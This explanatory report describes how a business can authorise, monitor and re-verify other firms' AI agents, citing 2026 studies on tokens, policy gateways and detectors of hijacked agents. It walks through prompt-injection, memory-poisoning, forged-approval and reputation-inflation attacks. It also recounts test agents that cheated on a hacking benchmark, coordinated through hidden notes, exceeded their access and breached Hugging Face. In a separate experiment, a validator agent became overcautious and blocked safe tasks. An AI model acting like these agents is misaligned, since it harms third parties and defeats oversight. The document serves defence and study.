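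### What models do with a partner's record

A language model that remembers past dealings with a partner may treat that partner differently because of them, even without a formula. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a survival game in which checking a partner's work costs money and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal.

Four agents need a four-part password to escape. Each knows the answer to one puzzle. For the other puzzles, it can see who endorses an answer but not the answer. In each round, an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to check a puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Agents that escape keep their remaining coins as their score.

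Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth was a scripted partner whose answers were right or wrong on a fixed schedule. Nobody told the other agents when it was wrong, so they had to infer this from conflicting endorsements or a volunteer's death. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with a version of itself with no memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | With a reliable partner | Change | Partner wrong in first game only | Coins per game with a reliable partner |
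|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 | 3.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 | 3.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 | 3.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 | 0.86 |

Four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when the partner was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut its checks by less, and Chen's text and appendix are inconsistent about whether that reduction was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed.

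After a single failure in the first game, most models checked more than they did with a reliable partner, although Sonnet's total was almost the same. GPT-5.1 raised the share of its checks that went to the unreliable partner from 7% to 48%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it from 3% to 28%. But Opus and Sonnet continued to spread their checks across the team, including agents that had never been wrong.

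Both models also aimed a larger share of their checks at a partner whose failures came close together. When the partner failed in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at that partner, compared with 24% when the failures came in games one and five. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Neither model made many more checks in total, so the clustered failures mainly changed which partners they checked. Chen suggests that two failures in a row look like a pattern of unreliability in a way that scattered ones don't.

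The update rule described earlier, by contrast, gives both schedules the same final score if it doesn't include forgetting. If it does, the spread-out failures produce the lower score because one of them is more recent. A model that relies on its own memory may therefore penalize attacks less than a formula would when the attacker leaves time between them.

#### Constant checking lost

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score in all six scenarios, including those where the partner failed repeatedly. GPT-5.1, which made the fewest checks, always had the highest. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered, and 1% because an agent volunteered a wrong password. Its agents kept checking and rarely made a decision.

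Chen concludes that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible isn't a safety policy. That is a fair warning to anyone who would have Ana's agent query every change of date, but the evidence for it is limited. Chen compared different models and didn't vary how much any one of them checked, so Flash may have lost partly because it is a weaker model. Chen also did only 5 runs per model with the reliable partner and 10 for each schedule of failures.

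The result doesn't settle what Ana should do about hijacking, because Chen's partner was unreliable but not hostile. It failed on schedule whether or not the others were watching. An attacker would wait until they stopped watching, and with a reliable partner GPT-5.1 made fewer than one check every two games.

Checking was also more reliable in the game than it would be for Ana. An agent could use a coin to see the puzzle and solve it independently. If Ana's agent asks Ben's compromised agent to confirm the new bank account, the attacker controls the answer.

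The consequences also differ. Every game had similar stakes, and an agent that hesitated could die within a round. Ana's requests range from moving a proof to paying $2,000, and a bill can usually wait until she has phoned Ben.

### Good records that cost little

A patient attacker wants to build a good record with as little effort as possible. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Under Ana's scoring rule without forgetting, a new contact could reach a score of 0.98 by moving 50 delivery dates, then send its first bill.

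Ana could keep separate scores for dates, files and bills. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's honesty in one setting can be a poor guide to its honesty in another. They had groups of five agents play six economic games, announcing their moves before making them. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 61.9% in another. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Some broken announcements did no harm, such as when Llama's agents announced the selfish choice in one game and then made the cooperative one.

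Separate scores take longer to build. A contact that sends two bills a week needs 25 weeks to send 50. Until then, a system can use evidence from related tasks, on the assumption that an agent that is good at one is probably good at the other.

Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, show how an attacker can exploit this. They used published results for 14 agents on tasks in seven simulated apps, and a router that sent each task to the agent with the best estimated score. They added an attacker with a perfect record in a note-taking app and no record in phone tasks. The router gave borrowed evidence only a tenth of the normal weight, but it still sent the phone tasks to the attacker. The gap in ability between the router's choice and the best agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 1.

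The low weight didn't help because it cancelled out. If an attacker has completed B easy tasks with success rate s, and borrowed evidence has weight β, its estimated score on the harder task is:

(β × B × s) ÷ (β × B) = s

One easy success is therefore as good as a hundred, and limiting how many easy tasks an agent may complete makes no difference.

Only one of the defences Xia and Wang tested stopped the attack. It refused to borrow evidence for an agent that had never attempted the harder task. An attacker can get round this by attempting one such task and failing, but it then needs 64 successes on easy tasks before the router chooses it again. After two or more failures, 64 successes weren't enough.

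Ana can apply the same rule by giving a contact no credit for bills until it has sent some good ones. That protects her from a newcomer with a record of date changes, but not from whoever hijacks Ben's agent, which has sent genuine bills for three years.

#### Ratings from strangers

Ana might also look up how others have rated a new contact. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a public standard for registering and rating agents, on three blockchains up to May 2026. Almost anyone can rate an agent without proving they have ever dealt with it. Depending on the blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

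One more top rating was enough to raise the typical rated agent's average above 90 out of 100, and submitting it cost between $0.0027 and $0.055. A single rating can also ruin a good average because the system accepts extreme values. A competitor could therefore damage Ben's reputation just as cheaply.

Xiong and colleagues flagged 59–91% of reviewers as probably coordinated because their accounts traced back to shared sources of money. Shared funding doesn't prove manipulation, but the ratings would be weak evidence even if every reviewer were independent. Ana would do better to rely on her own dealings with a contact, or on a reference from someone she knows.

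### Waiting for the largest prize

Even a genuine record can lead Ana to trust a contact with too much. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer's agent that bases payment decisions directly on a reputation score may put any amount at risk, because the score doesn't limit the loss.

Suppose Ben makes a profit of $160 a week from Ana's business (another assumption). If he cheated her out of $2,000 and lost her as a customer, he would gain 12.5 weeks' profit. An honest relationship is worth more to him than that unless he expects it to end soon. But if Ana had rewarded his good record by raising his limit to $20,000, he could gain almost two and a half years' profit by cheating, which might tempt him if he were about to retire.

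Losing future profits would deter a hijacker no more than losing a bond would, because both belong to Ben. If the limit rises with each clean month, the hijacker also has every reason to wait.

A fixed ceiling removes that reward. Once a contact reaches it, another month of good behaviour doesn't increase what an attacker can take, and each month of waiting risks Ben noticing something wrong. Ana can still let a good record raise Ben's agent to the ceiling.

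## Checking each request on its own authority

A fixed ceiling limits what Ben's agent can obtain, but Ana's agent still has to decide which requests below the ceiling to carry out. It can do so in five steps:

1. Authenticate the sender.
2. Establish which principal authorised the request, and for what.
3. Confirm that the credential covers this task, scope and time, and that nobody has used it before.
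4. Apply a policy check outside the model.
5. Ask Ana through a separate channel if the action exceeds the contact's limit.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should decide whether to allow a tool call at the moment the agent is about to make it. A permission granted at the start of a session can't reflect what the agent has read since. The review also distinguishes a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where each piece of content came from. For the false $1,900 bill, the first record leads to Ben and the second to the paper merchant's price list. Ana can see the second record only as far back as the message from Ben's agent.

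The checks take almost no computing time. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, timed a similar set of six checks at under a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases. The main burdens are writing the rules and dealing with the legitimate requests they block. If Ana's system can't complete a check, it should refuse the request, because otherwise an attacker could get a request through by disrupting the check.

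### Who sent it?

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to authenticate every request it receives, including later messages in the same conversation. It leaves each operator to decide what an authenticated sender may do.

Identity also matters when Ana's agent contacts Ben's. Ana's agent first reads the AgentCard of Ben's agent, which gives the address where it receives work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address.

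A signature on the card can expose the change. The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, and signs the result. Ana's agent does the same conversion before checking the signature, so a difference in layout alone can't make the check fail. But A2A makes signing optional and only recommends that readers check the signature.

The signature may also come with a link to the key that verifies it. An impostor could sign a false card with a new key, link to that key and pass the check. Ana's agent should therefore use the key she stored when she first accepted Ben as a contact.

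Even then, the signature proves only that the holder of Ben's key published this text. Ghumare treats deciding whether to trust the organisation behind a key as a separate step. Hu and Rong add that signing an agent's description of itself doesn't make the description true.

### On whose authority?

Ana's agent next needs to know whether Ben wanted this request made and whether Ana has permitted the action. A message from Ben's agent can't establish either, even if it states that both have approved. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) treats forged approvals and policies as a separate class of attack and notes that checking an approval's source can reveal the forgery. Ana's agent should look for her approval in her own records, which Ben's agent can't edit.

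Ben's wishes are harder to establish. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google, PayPal and others introduced for purchases by agents, uses signed records called mandates. According to Hu and Rong, a mandate records what a user has authorised, such as a spending cap or the contents of a shopping cart, and whether a person was present. Ben could sign a mandate for any unusual request, but this would help against a hijacking only if he signed with a key his agent can't use, such as one on his phone.

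Even then, if planted text led Ben's agent to recommend a bad purchase and Ben signed, the mandate would be valid.

Ben's agent might instead attach an estimate, for example that it is 95% sure Ben wants this. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that sending a bare score to another company is worse than sending nothing if the recipient believes it without checking. Ana's agent can't check the number without the conversation it is based on, and sending that conversation would expose Ben's private business.

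Ana can pay a routine bill without proof that Ben requested payment if she ordered the job and the money goes to an account she has confirmed. Her own order is enough authority. Even if Ben hadn't requested the payment, it would still go to him.

### Tokens that work once

Suppose Ana orders leaflets from Ben as job 212. Her system creates a token, a small signed record that lets Ben's agent submit one bill for that job, for up to $400, payable to Ben's confirmed account, within 30 days. When the bill arrives, a gateway between Ana's agent and her bank checks that:

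- Ana's system issued the token, and Ben's agent is the one presenting it
- the action, job, amount and account all match
- the token hasn't expired, and nobody has used it.

The gateway marks the token as used before it pays, so two copies that arrive together can't both succeed. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) also ties each credential to a version of the policy. A token issued under Ana's old rules would then stop working when she changed them.

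Muruaga applies the same idea to human approvals. Each approval contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact action and its details. Changing one digit of an account number changes the fingerprint, so the approval no longer matches. In Muruaga's own tests, the system rejected expired approvals, approvals that had already been used, and approvals that an attacker tried to reuse with different details.

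A valid token proves that Ana's system granted this permission and that nobody has used it yet. It doesn't prove that Ben's agent is still working for Ben, because an attacker who steers the agent can use every token it holds. Requiring a token for each request still limits what the attacker can do. The false $1,900 bill would fail because Ana never ordered the job, so no token exists for it.

#### Passing on part of a permission

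Tokens become riskier when agents pass them on. *CAPMAS* (2026) points out that nobody can edit a standard signed token, so an agent that wants help with one task has to hand over all the permissions in it. To avoid this, the agent can either ask the issuer for a new token with fewer permissions or use a format that lets a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, give exact rules for the narrower token. It must cover the same action and resource as its parent. If b is the number of uses allowed, e the expiry time and d the number of further times the permission may change hands, the new token's values (marked ′) must satisfy:

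b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Ana can enforce her earlier rule that Ben's permissions stop at Ben's agent by issuing tokens with d = 0. Once she has approved Ben's binder for job 212, she could issue a token with d = 1 that lets Ben's agent open files 20 times over ten days. Ben's agent could then let the binder's agent open files three times over two days, and the binder's agent couldn't pass that permission on. If Ben's agent signed a token for 30 openings, Ana's gateway would reject it.

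These conditions compare each token only with its parent, so Ben's agent could create five tokens with 20 openings each. To prevent this, the gateway should also count every opening against the original 20.

Narrowing proves that a permission didn't grow as it passed between agents, but not that the original permission was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model may choose the initial scope, and if that scope is too broad, every later token can inherit the mistake.

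Suresh and Gao leave secure delegation between separately run organisations to future work. Ana avoids part of the problem because her own gateway both issues and checks the tokens, but she still has to find out which key belongs to the binder's agent.

### Rules outside the model

A policy check can refuse an action even when the token is valid. One check in Suresh and Gao's system is on where sensitive details came from. Ana could mark the account number on a payment as sensitive, and list her supplier records and her own instructions as trusted sources. The gateway would then refuse any payment to an account number that appeared only in a message or document from outside.

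Checking each request on its own authority addresses a mistake that *AIRGuard* (2026) calls authority confusion. For example, a valid email address in a document the agent has read is not necessarily one the agent is allowed to write to.

Suresh and Gao tested their system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two public collections of tasks in which planted text tries to misdirect an agent.

| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded without the system | With it |
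|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | 33.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, InjecAgent | 12.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o, InjecAgent | 23.2% | 8.6% |

Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tools can't prevent. The others used a detail or a source that the policy didn't cover. When there was no attack, agents using the system completed 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points fewer tasks. Suresh and Gao ran each test once and wrote the policies themselves, using descriptions of the tools and tasks.

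The source check works only while the system keeps a record of where a detail came from. If Ana's agent saved a false account number in its notes and read it back a month later, the number might appear to come from her. Suresh and Gao have not yet extended their tracking to an agent's long-term memory.

### When the reviewer fails

The experiment by Safin and colleagues, cited earlier for its stolen-key result, shows what tokens and policy checks can do after another agent has failed. A supervisor passed each task to a researcher to gather information, then to a validator to review the task, and finally to an executor to carry it out on a database of 1,000 email records from the energy company Enron. Of the 60 tasks, 36 were safe and 24 unsafe. When authorisation was on, the executor required a signed, single-use token for the task and checked a separate policy.

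Safin and colleagues tried two attacks. In memory poisoning, a compromised routine replaced the validator and wrote a forged approval into the record that all four agents shared. In the other attack, the researcher retrieved a document containing a false statement that someone had already approved the task, and the validator read the researcher's summary of it.

They used separate measures for the damage done and for the failure of the review:

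unsafe action rate = unsafe tasks carried out ÷ all unsafe tasks

judgment bypass rate = unsafe tasks that escaped genuine review ÷ all unsafe tasks under attack

| Attack and protection | Unsafe action rate | Judgment bypass rate | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning, authorisation off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning, authorisation on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in a document, authorisation off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
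| Forged approval in a document, authorisation on | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |
| Forged approval in a document, authorisation and filter on | 0% | 4.2% | 7.4% |

The 100% bypass rate for memory poisoning is unsurprising, because the compromised routine never called the model. But with authorisation on, the owner of a system that measured only the final actions would have missed this failure and wouldn't have known that the validator needed repair.

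When the researchers tested the two safeguards separately, only the policy contained the attack, because the attacker held the signing key. Tokens can still help against attackers who don't have the key, as most don't. But the experiment didn't include such an attacker, so it doesn't measure how much tokens help.

The main policy was a copy of the labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks, so its perfect score shows that the executor followed the policy, not that the policy could identify unsafe actions. The researchers then wrote a second policy without using the labels. It listed which actions may touch which resources. This policy agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and again let no unsafe action through.

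#### Blocking honest work

Forged approvals in documents never led the validator to approve an unsafe task, but they unexpectedly made it so cautious that it blocked about half of the safe ones. Authorisation couldn't prevent this because it can only stop actions that the validator has already approved. Safin and colleagues attribute the difference between 59.3% and 49.1% to variation in the model's judgement.

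An attacker who can't get a false bill past Ana's agent might still disrupt her business by planting obvious forgeries in Ben's proofs. Her agent would start refusing genuine work, and Ana might switch the checks off in response.

The filter was an extra call to the same model, placed between the researcher and the validator. It removed claims that a task had already been approved or didn't need checking, and left the rest alone. It couldn't approve or block anything. With the filter on, the validator blocked 8 of 108 safe tasks over three runs, compared with 53 without it.

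The validator also approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks after the filter had removed the obvious warning sign. The policy check stopped all three, so the filter shouldn't replace it, though the filter is useful for letting legitimate tasks proceed.

These results come from one model, Gemma 4 31B, in one software framework. Each run used the same 60 tasks, and the test that separated tokens from the policy had only one run. The 49.1% figure is especially uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 28.1% to 70.0%. The forgeries were blatant, which probably explains why the filter caught 97.2% of them, and subtler ones might get past it more often. The same group also wrote both policies. Ana would have to write hers without a list of correct answers to check it against.

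### Asking Ana

When a request exceeds Ben's limit, Ana has to decide, and her agent must not be able to answer for her. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how text planted on a web page can lead a browser agent to submit a service's real consent form, giving an outsider access to the user's account. The usual defence against forged forms doesn't help, because the form is real and the agent submits it from the user's own session.

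Ana's approvals should therefore go through something her agent can't operate, such as an app on her phone. The gateway should base the approval question on the action it is about to perform, since a summary by her agent could contain the attacker's wording.

In A2A, an agent can pause a task by marking it as needing authorisation, and leave the requester to obtain that authorisation. If Ana's agent did this with a request from Ben's hijacked agent, it would be asking the hijacked agent to get the approval, so it should contact Ana directly instead. Ghumare stresses that pausing a task doesn't authorise it, and that an approval given during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task.

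A refusal can also do harm if nobody plans what happens next. Bhatia and Neuman describe an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, and a security monitor correctly stops the process, which protects the user's data but loses the deposit. They propose that the permission itself include a way to undo earlier steps. For Ana, a token to book a job could include the right to cancel it until printing starts.

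### Ben changes banks

Suppose Ben's agent asks Ana's agent to send all future payments to a new account. If Ana's agent checks only the signature, it will find the message genuine and update her supplier list.

No money moves that day. Over the following weeks, Ben's agent sends its usual two bills a week, averaging $400 each. Every bill matches a job Ana ordered, at the right price, and names the account in her records. If we assume Ben starts chasing missing payments after four weeks, the attacker will have collected about $3,200 by then, and Ana may still owe Ben for the work.

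With all five steps, the same request goes differently.

| Step | What Ana's system finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The signature belongs to Ben's agent | Pass |
| Authority | Ben hasn't signed the change with a key of his own, and Ana hasn't approved it | Fail |
| Token | Ben's agent has tokens to bill for current jobs, none to change an account | Fail |
| Policy | The new number appears only in a message from outside, and no tier allows the change | Fail |
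| Ana | She phones Ben on a number she already has, and he hasn't changed banks | Refuse, and warn Ben |

Any one of the three failures would stop the agent from making the change. The overlap protects Ana if she has made a mistake in one of the checks, such as issuing a token that is too broad. The phone call is still worthwhile because Ben might really have moved his account, and if he hasn't, he needs to know about the request.

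If Ana calls Ben and reads him the account number from the request, and he compares it with what his agent shows him, both numbers may come from the attacker. Instead, Ben should read her the number from a letter or card from his bank, and Ana should enter it herself. If her system then binds her approval to that exact number, her agent can't substitute another. Until she approves the new number, her agent can keep paying the old account, unless Ben tells her on the phone that he has closed it.

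### Harmful requests that pass every check

A hijacked contact can also do damage without breaking a rule. Muruaga ran the InjecAgent attacks assuming that the model always obeyed the attacker. The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, because each needed a forbidden combination of actions, such as reading private information and then sending it outside. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks meant to do direct harm succeeded, each through a single action that the agent had permission to take.

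The results for stolen data also depended on a complete list of forbidden combinations. Removing one pair let 39.9% of the thefts through. Muruaga's system starts a new history with each session, so an agent can also read a file in one session and send it in the next. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting what an agent can accumulate through many small actions is one of the main unsolved problems. Ana's weekly caps limit the money and the number of files, but they don't prevent every harmful combination.

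In a second set of tests, on AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks got past Muruaga's checks. In 14 of those attacks, the attacker used the same kind of action as the genuine task, most often creating a calendar entry.

Ben's agent could do something similar. Suppose Ana has ordered brochures for a trade fair that opens on Wednesday, and Ben's hijacked agent moves the delivery from Tuesday to Friday. The sender is genuine, the job is current, and Ben's tier lets his agent move delivery dates. The agent could also open the artwork for an unreleased product while the job to print it is open, because it needs the artwork to do the printing.

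Ana can write a rule against rescheduling a delivery to after the event it is for, which would block this request. But she can only write rules for harms she has thought of, and each new rule will also block some honest requests.

Bhatia and Neuman explain why better checking can't close the gap completely. A system can confirm afterwards whether an action followed the rules, but it can only estimate whether the action matches what a person wanted, because nobody has a formal definition of intent to check it against. They recommend reporting the two results separately and requiring a higher estimate before actions that are hard to reverse.

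Ana's agent could judge whether a Friday delivery makes sense and ask her when it seems odd. The agent would sometimes be wrong, and a well-written excuse could change its answer. If Ben's press had broken down, Friday might be the best he could offer, and an honest message from his agent could look exactly like the attacker's.

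## Re-verifying contacts and detecting a hijacked one

When a harmful request looks exactly like an honest one, Ana can sometimes learn more by examining the agent that sent it. If she found out an attacker had taken over Ben's agent on Monday, she would know to doubt everything it had sent since, including the Friday delivery.

### The hijacked contact as an insider

Companies have long had a similar problem with employees who turn against them. A dishonest bookkeeper has a real password, knows which invoices nobody reads and seldom needs to break a rule. A hijacked contact has the same advantages. Its credentials are genuine, its history with Ana shows the attacker how she orders and pays, and it can do a lot of harm without exceeding Ben's tier.

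Separation of duties and least privilege (giving people only the access they need) are standard precautions against insiders, and they carry over to AI agents almost unchanged. Both limit the damage even when nobody knows who the insider is, and Ana's limits already use them.

Baselines carry over less well. A baseline is a record of what somebody normally does, and it helps only if a disloyal insider behaves differently. *HBEE* (2026) identifies this as the assumption behind insider-threat detection. Nguyen and colleagues give an example baseline for customer-support agents, based on 30 days of data. The agents handle 85% of routine enquiries themselves, pass 12% to technical specialists and 3% to account managers, and take 45 seconds to respond on average. A sudden change in any of these figures would be worth investigating.

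But an employee's habits usually change slowly, while an agent's can change overnight when its owner installs a new model. Ben's agent might start writing longer messages or splitting one question into three, although nobody has hijacked it. New tools can also affect how well a detector works. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors that analyze the record of an agent's tool calls. When fewer than about half of the calls used tools from their training data, the ranking of the detectors reversed. A change to the training method largely removed the problem, but a buyer who picks the detector with the best published score may still get one of the worst for a contact with unfamiliar tools.

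Ben's agent shows none of the warning signs an investigator would look for in a person, such as debts, grievances or a sudden interest in other people's files. Watching Ben won't help either, because he is honest. A hijacking can also be brief. An agent may return to normal once the planted text drops out of its context, whereas an employee who has started stealing will probably still be stealing next week. A clean check therefore shows little about whether the agent will be safe the next day.

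Ana also can't count on her other contacts' agents to notice if Ben's agent is hijacked. *HBEE* simulated an organisation in which one insider was a language model that adapted its behaviour. The insider drew less suspicion from its peers than a random innocent colleague did, while its individual anomaly score stayed about the same. The simulation isn't a calibrated model of a real workplace, but it is a reason for Ana not to treat other agents' silence as evidence that Ben's agent is safe.

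### An intrusion with no outside attacker

Agents can also act like malicious insiders without being hijacked. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face mentioned earlier, because both companies published accounts of it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, and some inferred that Hugging Face might store them. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack the company.

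The agents started with shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. In May they began leaving notes for each other there, which, according to OpenAI's technical report, didn't require exploiting any vulnerability. Later they did exploit flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, where one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed by accident. An identity check would have accepted both these and the Artifactory credentials.

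OpenAI had several warnings. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The alert seemed to have an innocent explanation, since a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

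The clearest evidence was in the agents' written reasoning. One agent paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, though that may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

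For Ana, the case shows that an alert is useful only if the recipient can test the innocent explanation. It also shows how much depends on information that only an agent's owner can see.

### What Ana can check again, and when

Ana's agent accepted Ben's agent three years ago. Re-verification means repeating the checks behind that decision while the relationship continues. Ana can repeat four of them.

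| What to check | When | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every session | An impostor, or a key that Ben has replaced | A hijacking, because the key is genuine |
| Software and model version | Every session | A change that makes the old baseline unreliable | A false version number |
| Ben's continued consent | Every three months, and before unusual commitments | An agent he has retired, or a limit he has lowered | A hijacking he hasn't noticed |
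| Behaviour against its own history | All the time | A departure from the agent's habits | An attacker who imitates them |

Consent is easy to neglect because it seems settled. Reid and colleagues describe a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller now has an agreement the buyer never wanted, which in practice has to be resolved through a dispute. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent seek confirmation just before it commits. Ana can ask for the same confirmation on large jobs, provided it comes from Ben himself and not only from his agent.

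Ana can't verify the version of Ben's software because his own agent reports it, and an attacker could announce a false update to explain away strange behaviour. Her agent should therefore be stricter for a while after it hears of an update. For example, it could send her every bill from Ben for two weeks while it collects a new baseline, which would give her about four bills to read.

The baseline should compare Ben's agent with its own past rather than with Ana's other contacts, because a printer's agent and an accountant's normally behave very differently. Ana can build it entirely from her own records of how many requests arrive each week and at what hours, which files the agent opens, what it bills and where the money goes. It measures whether requests are usual, while a reputation score measures whether they turned out well.

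A patient attacker can exploit a baseline that constantly updates itself. If Ben's hijacked agent opened one more file each week, every week would look much like the last. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) deals with a similar problem by updating its baseline only from agents it hasn't flagged and by limiting how fast the baseline changes. Ana could more simply compare each week with the same three months of last year as well as with the week before.

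### Requests that call for an extra check

Scheduled checks leave gaps, so some requests should also trigger a check. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that harm rarely shows in a single action. A transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it. Those triggers should therefore depend on what came before the request as well as on its wording.

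| Trigger | Possible innocent reason | Extra check |
|---|---|---|
| A type of request that Ben's agent has never made | Ben offers a new service | Ask Ben whether he wants his agent to do this |
| A new payee or account | Ben has changed banks | Phone Ben on a known number |
| Urgency | A slot on the press is about to go | Look for the deadline in Ana's own records, then ask Ben |
| An instruction to skip approval | Ben's agent has misread an old arrangement | Refuse the shortcut and tell both principals |
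| A request to continue on another channel | Ben has new software | Stay on the old channel until Ben confirms |
| Activity after a long silence | Ben was on holiday | Repeat the identity and consent checks |

The first trigger works only if the contact has some history. Ben's agent has made 7,800 requests, so a new type of request from it is notable, whereas almost everything a new contact does is new.

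Urgency matters because it tends to make models comply, as it did in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and in the Hugging Face intrusion. An instruction to skip approval is stronger evidence of a hijacked contact, since an honest contact with a permitted request gains little by asking Ana's agent to bypass her.

A change of channel can take the conversation away from Ana's checks, even if it looks harmless. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a planted prompt led an OpenClaw agent to set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted messages from the attacker's bot over Telegram. If Ana's gateway monitors only the usual connection, such a switch would end her oversight without triggering any other rule.

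Whatever the trigger, the answer has to come from Ben and not from his agent. Ana's agent can hold the request until she reaches him.

An attacker can learn to avoid triggers, as with any published rule. For example, moving the brochure delivery to Friday would set off none of the triggers in the table.

### What stops at the boundary

Ana's records show the false bill, but only Ben's show the doctored price list that led to it. Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain when nothing links two organisations' records.

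An organisation can detect and reconstruct an attack before it can identify the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a system using a language model to sort security data found an intrusion by combining many separate signals. Hugging Face then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which let it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. When it published its findings on July 16, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

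OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an alert inside OpenAI started a separate investigation. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them. This match was the first sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident.

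Ben's hijacked agent could exploit the same gap without trying. If it sent one odd request to each of 20 customers, each customer would see only one, while Ben's log would show all 20. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of separate monitoring systems, since each agent can look normal on its own while the pattern across them is alarming.

Reid and colleagues recommend a shared log that reveals tampering, in which each organisation signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the organisation to its record but doesn't prove the record is true. Two small businesses are unlikely to build such a log, but Ana and Ben could still agree to keep their records for a fixed period, put the job number in every message, and phone each other about anything suspicious. Ben would gain the most from this, because 20 customers comparing notes with him could expose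 a hijacking he had missed.

### How well detectors work

Researchers have built detectors that try to identify compromised agents automatically. Among the more ambitious is *INFA-GUARD* (January 2026), which starts from the observation that removing the original attacker isn't enough. When Zhou, Lu and colleagues defended a group of agents only against the attackers, the agents those attackers had already infected kept spreading false information.

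The system represents the group as a network and converts each round of messages into numbers that capture their meaning and how they have changed. It then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that an attacker has infected it. Because an infected agent must have caught the infection from a neighbour, the system may stop suspecting an isolated agent, or look for the source among that agent's neighbours if the suspicion is growing. It replaces attackers with copies of a healthy agent and rewrites the replies of infected ones.

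After three rounds of conversation, tool attacks had misled 67.5% of agents running on GPT-4o-mini without a defence, and 2.1% with *INFA-GUARD*. The defence also reduced the share misled by false information planted in memory from 38.3% to 6.1%. It was less effective against misleading prompts about common-sense questions, where the share fell from 59.3% to 23.3%. Tool attacks misled only 14.3% of agents running on Qwen3-235B without a defence. *INFA-GUARD* reduced this to 3.7%, but a competing defence did better.

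These figures measure the damage left after both detection and repair. Zhou and colleagues don't report what share of compromised agents the system identified or how many healthy ones it flagged by mistake. The system needs labelled examples to learn from and at least one round of messages before it can act.

Ana could not run it across her contacts anyway, because it needs to read every agent's messages and replace agents at will. Its rule about neighbours could also mislead her. If one of Ben's other customers had infected his agent, Ana wouldn't see that customer, and Ben's agent would look like an isolated case, which the rule may dismiss.

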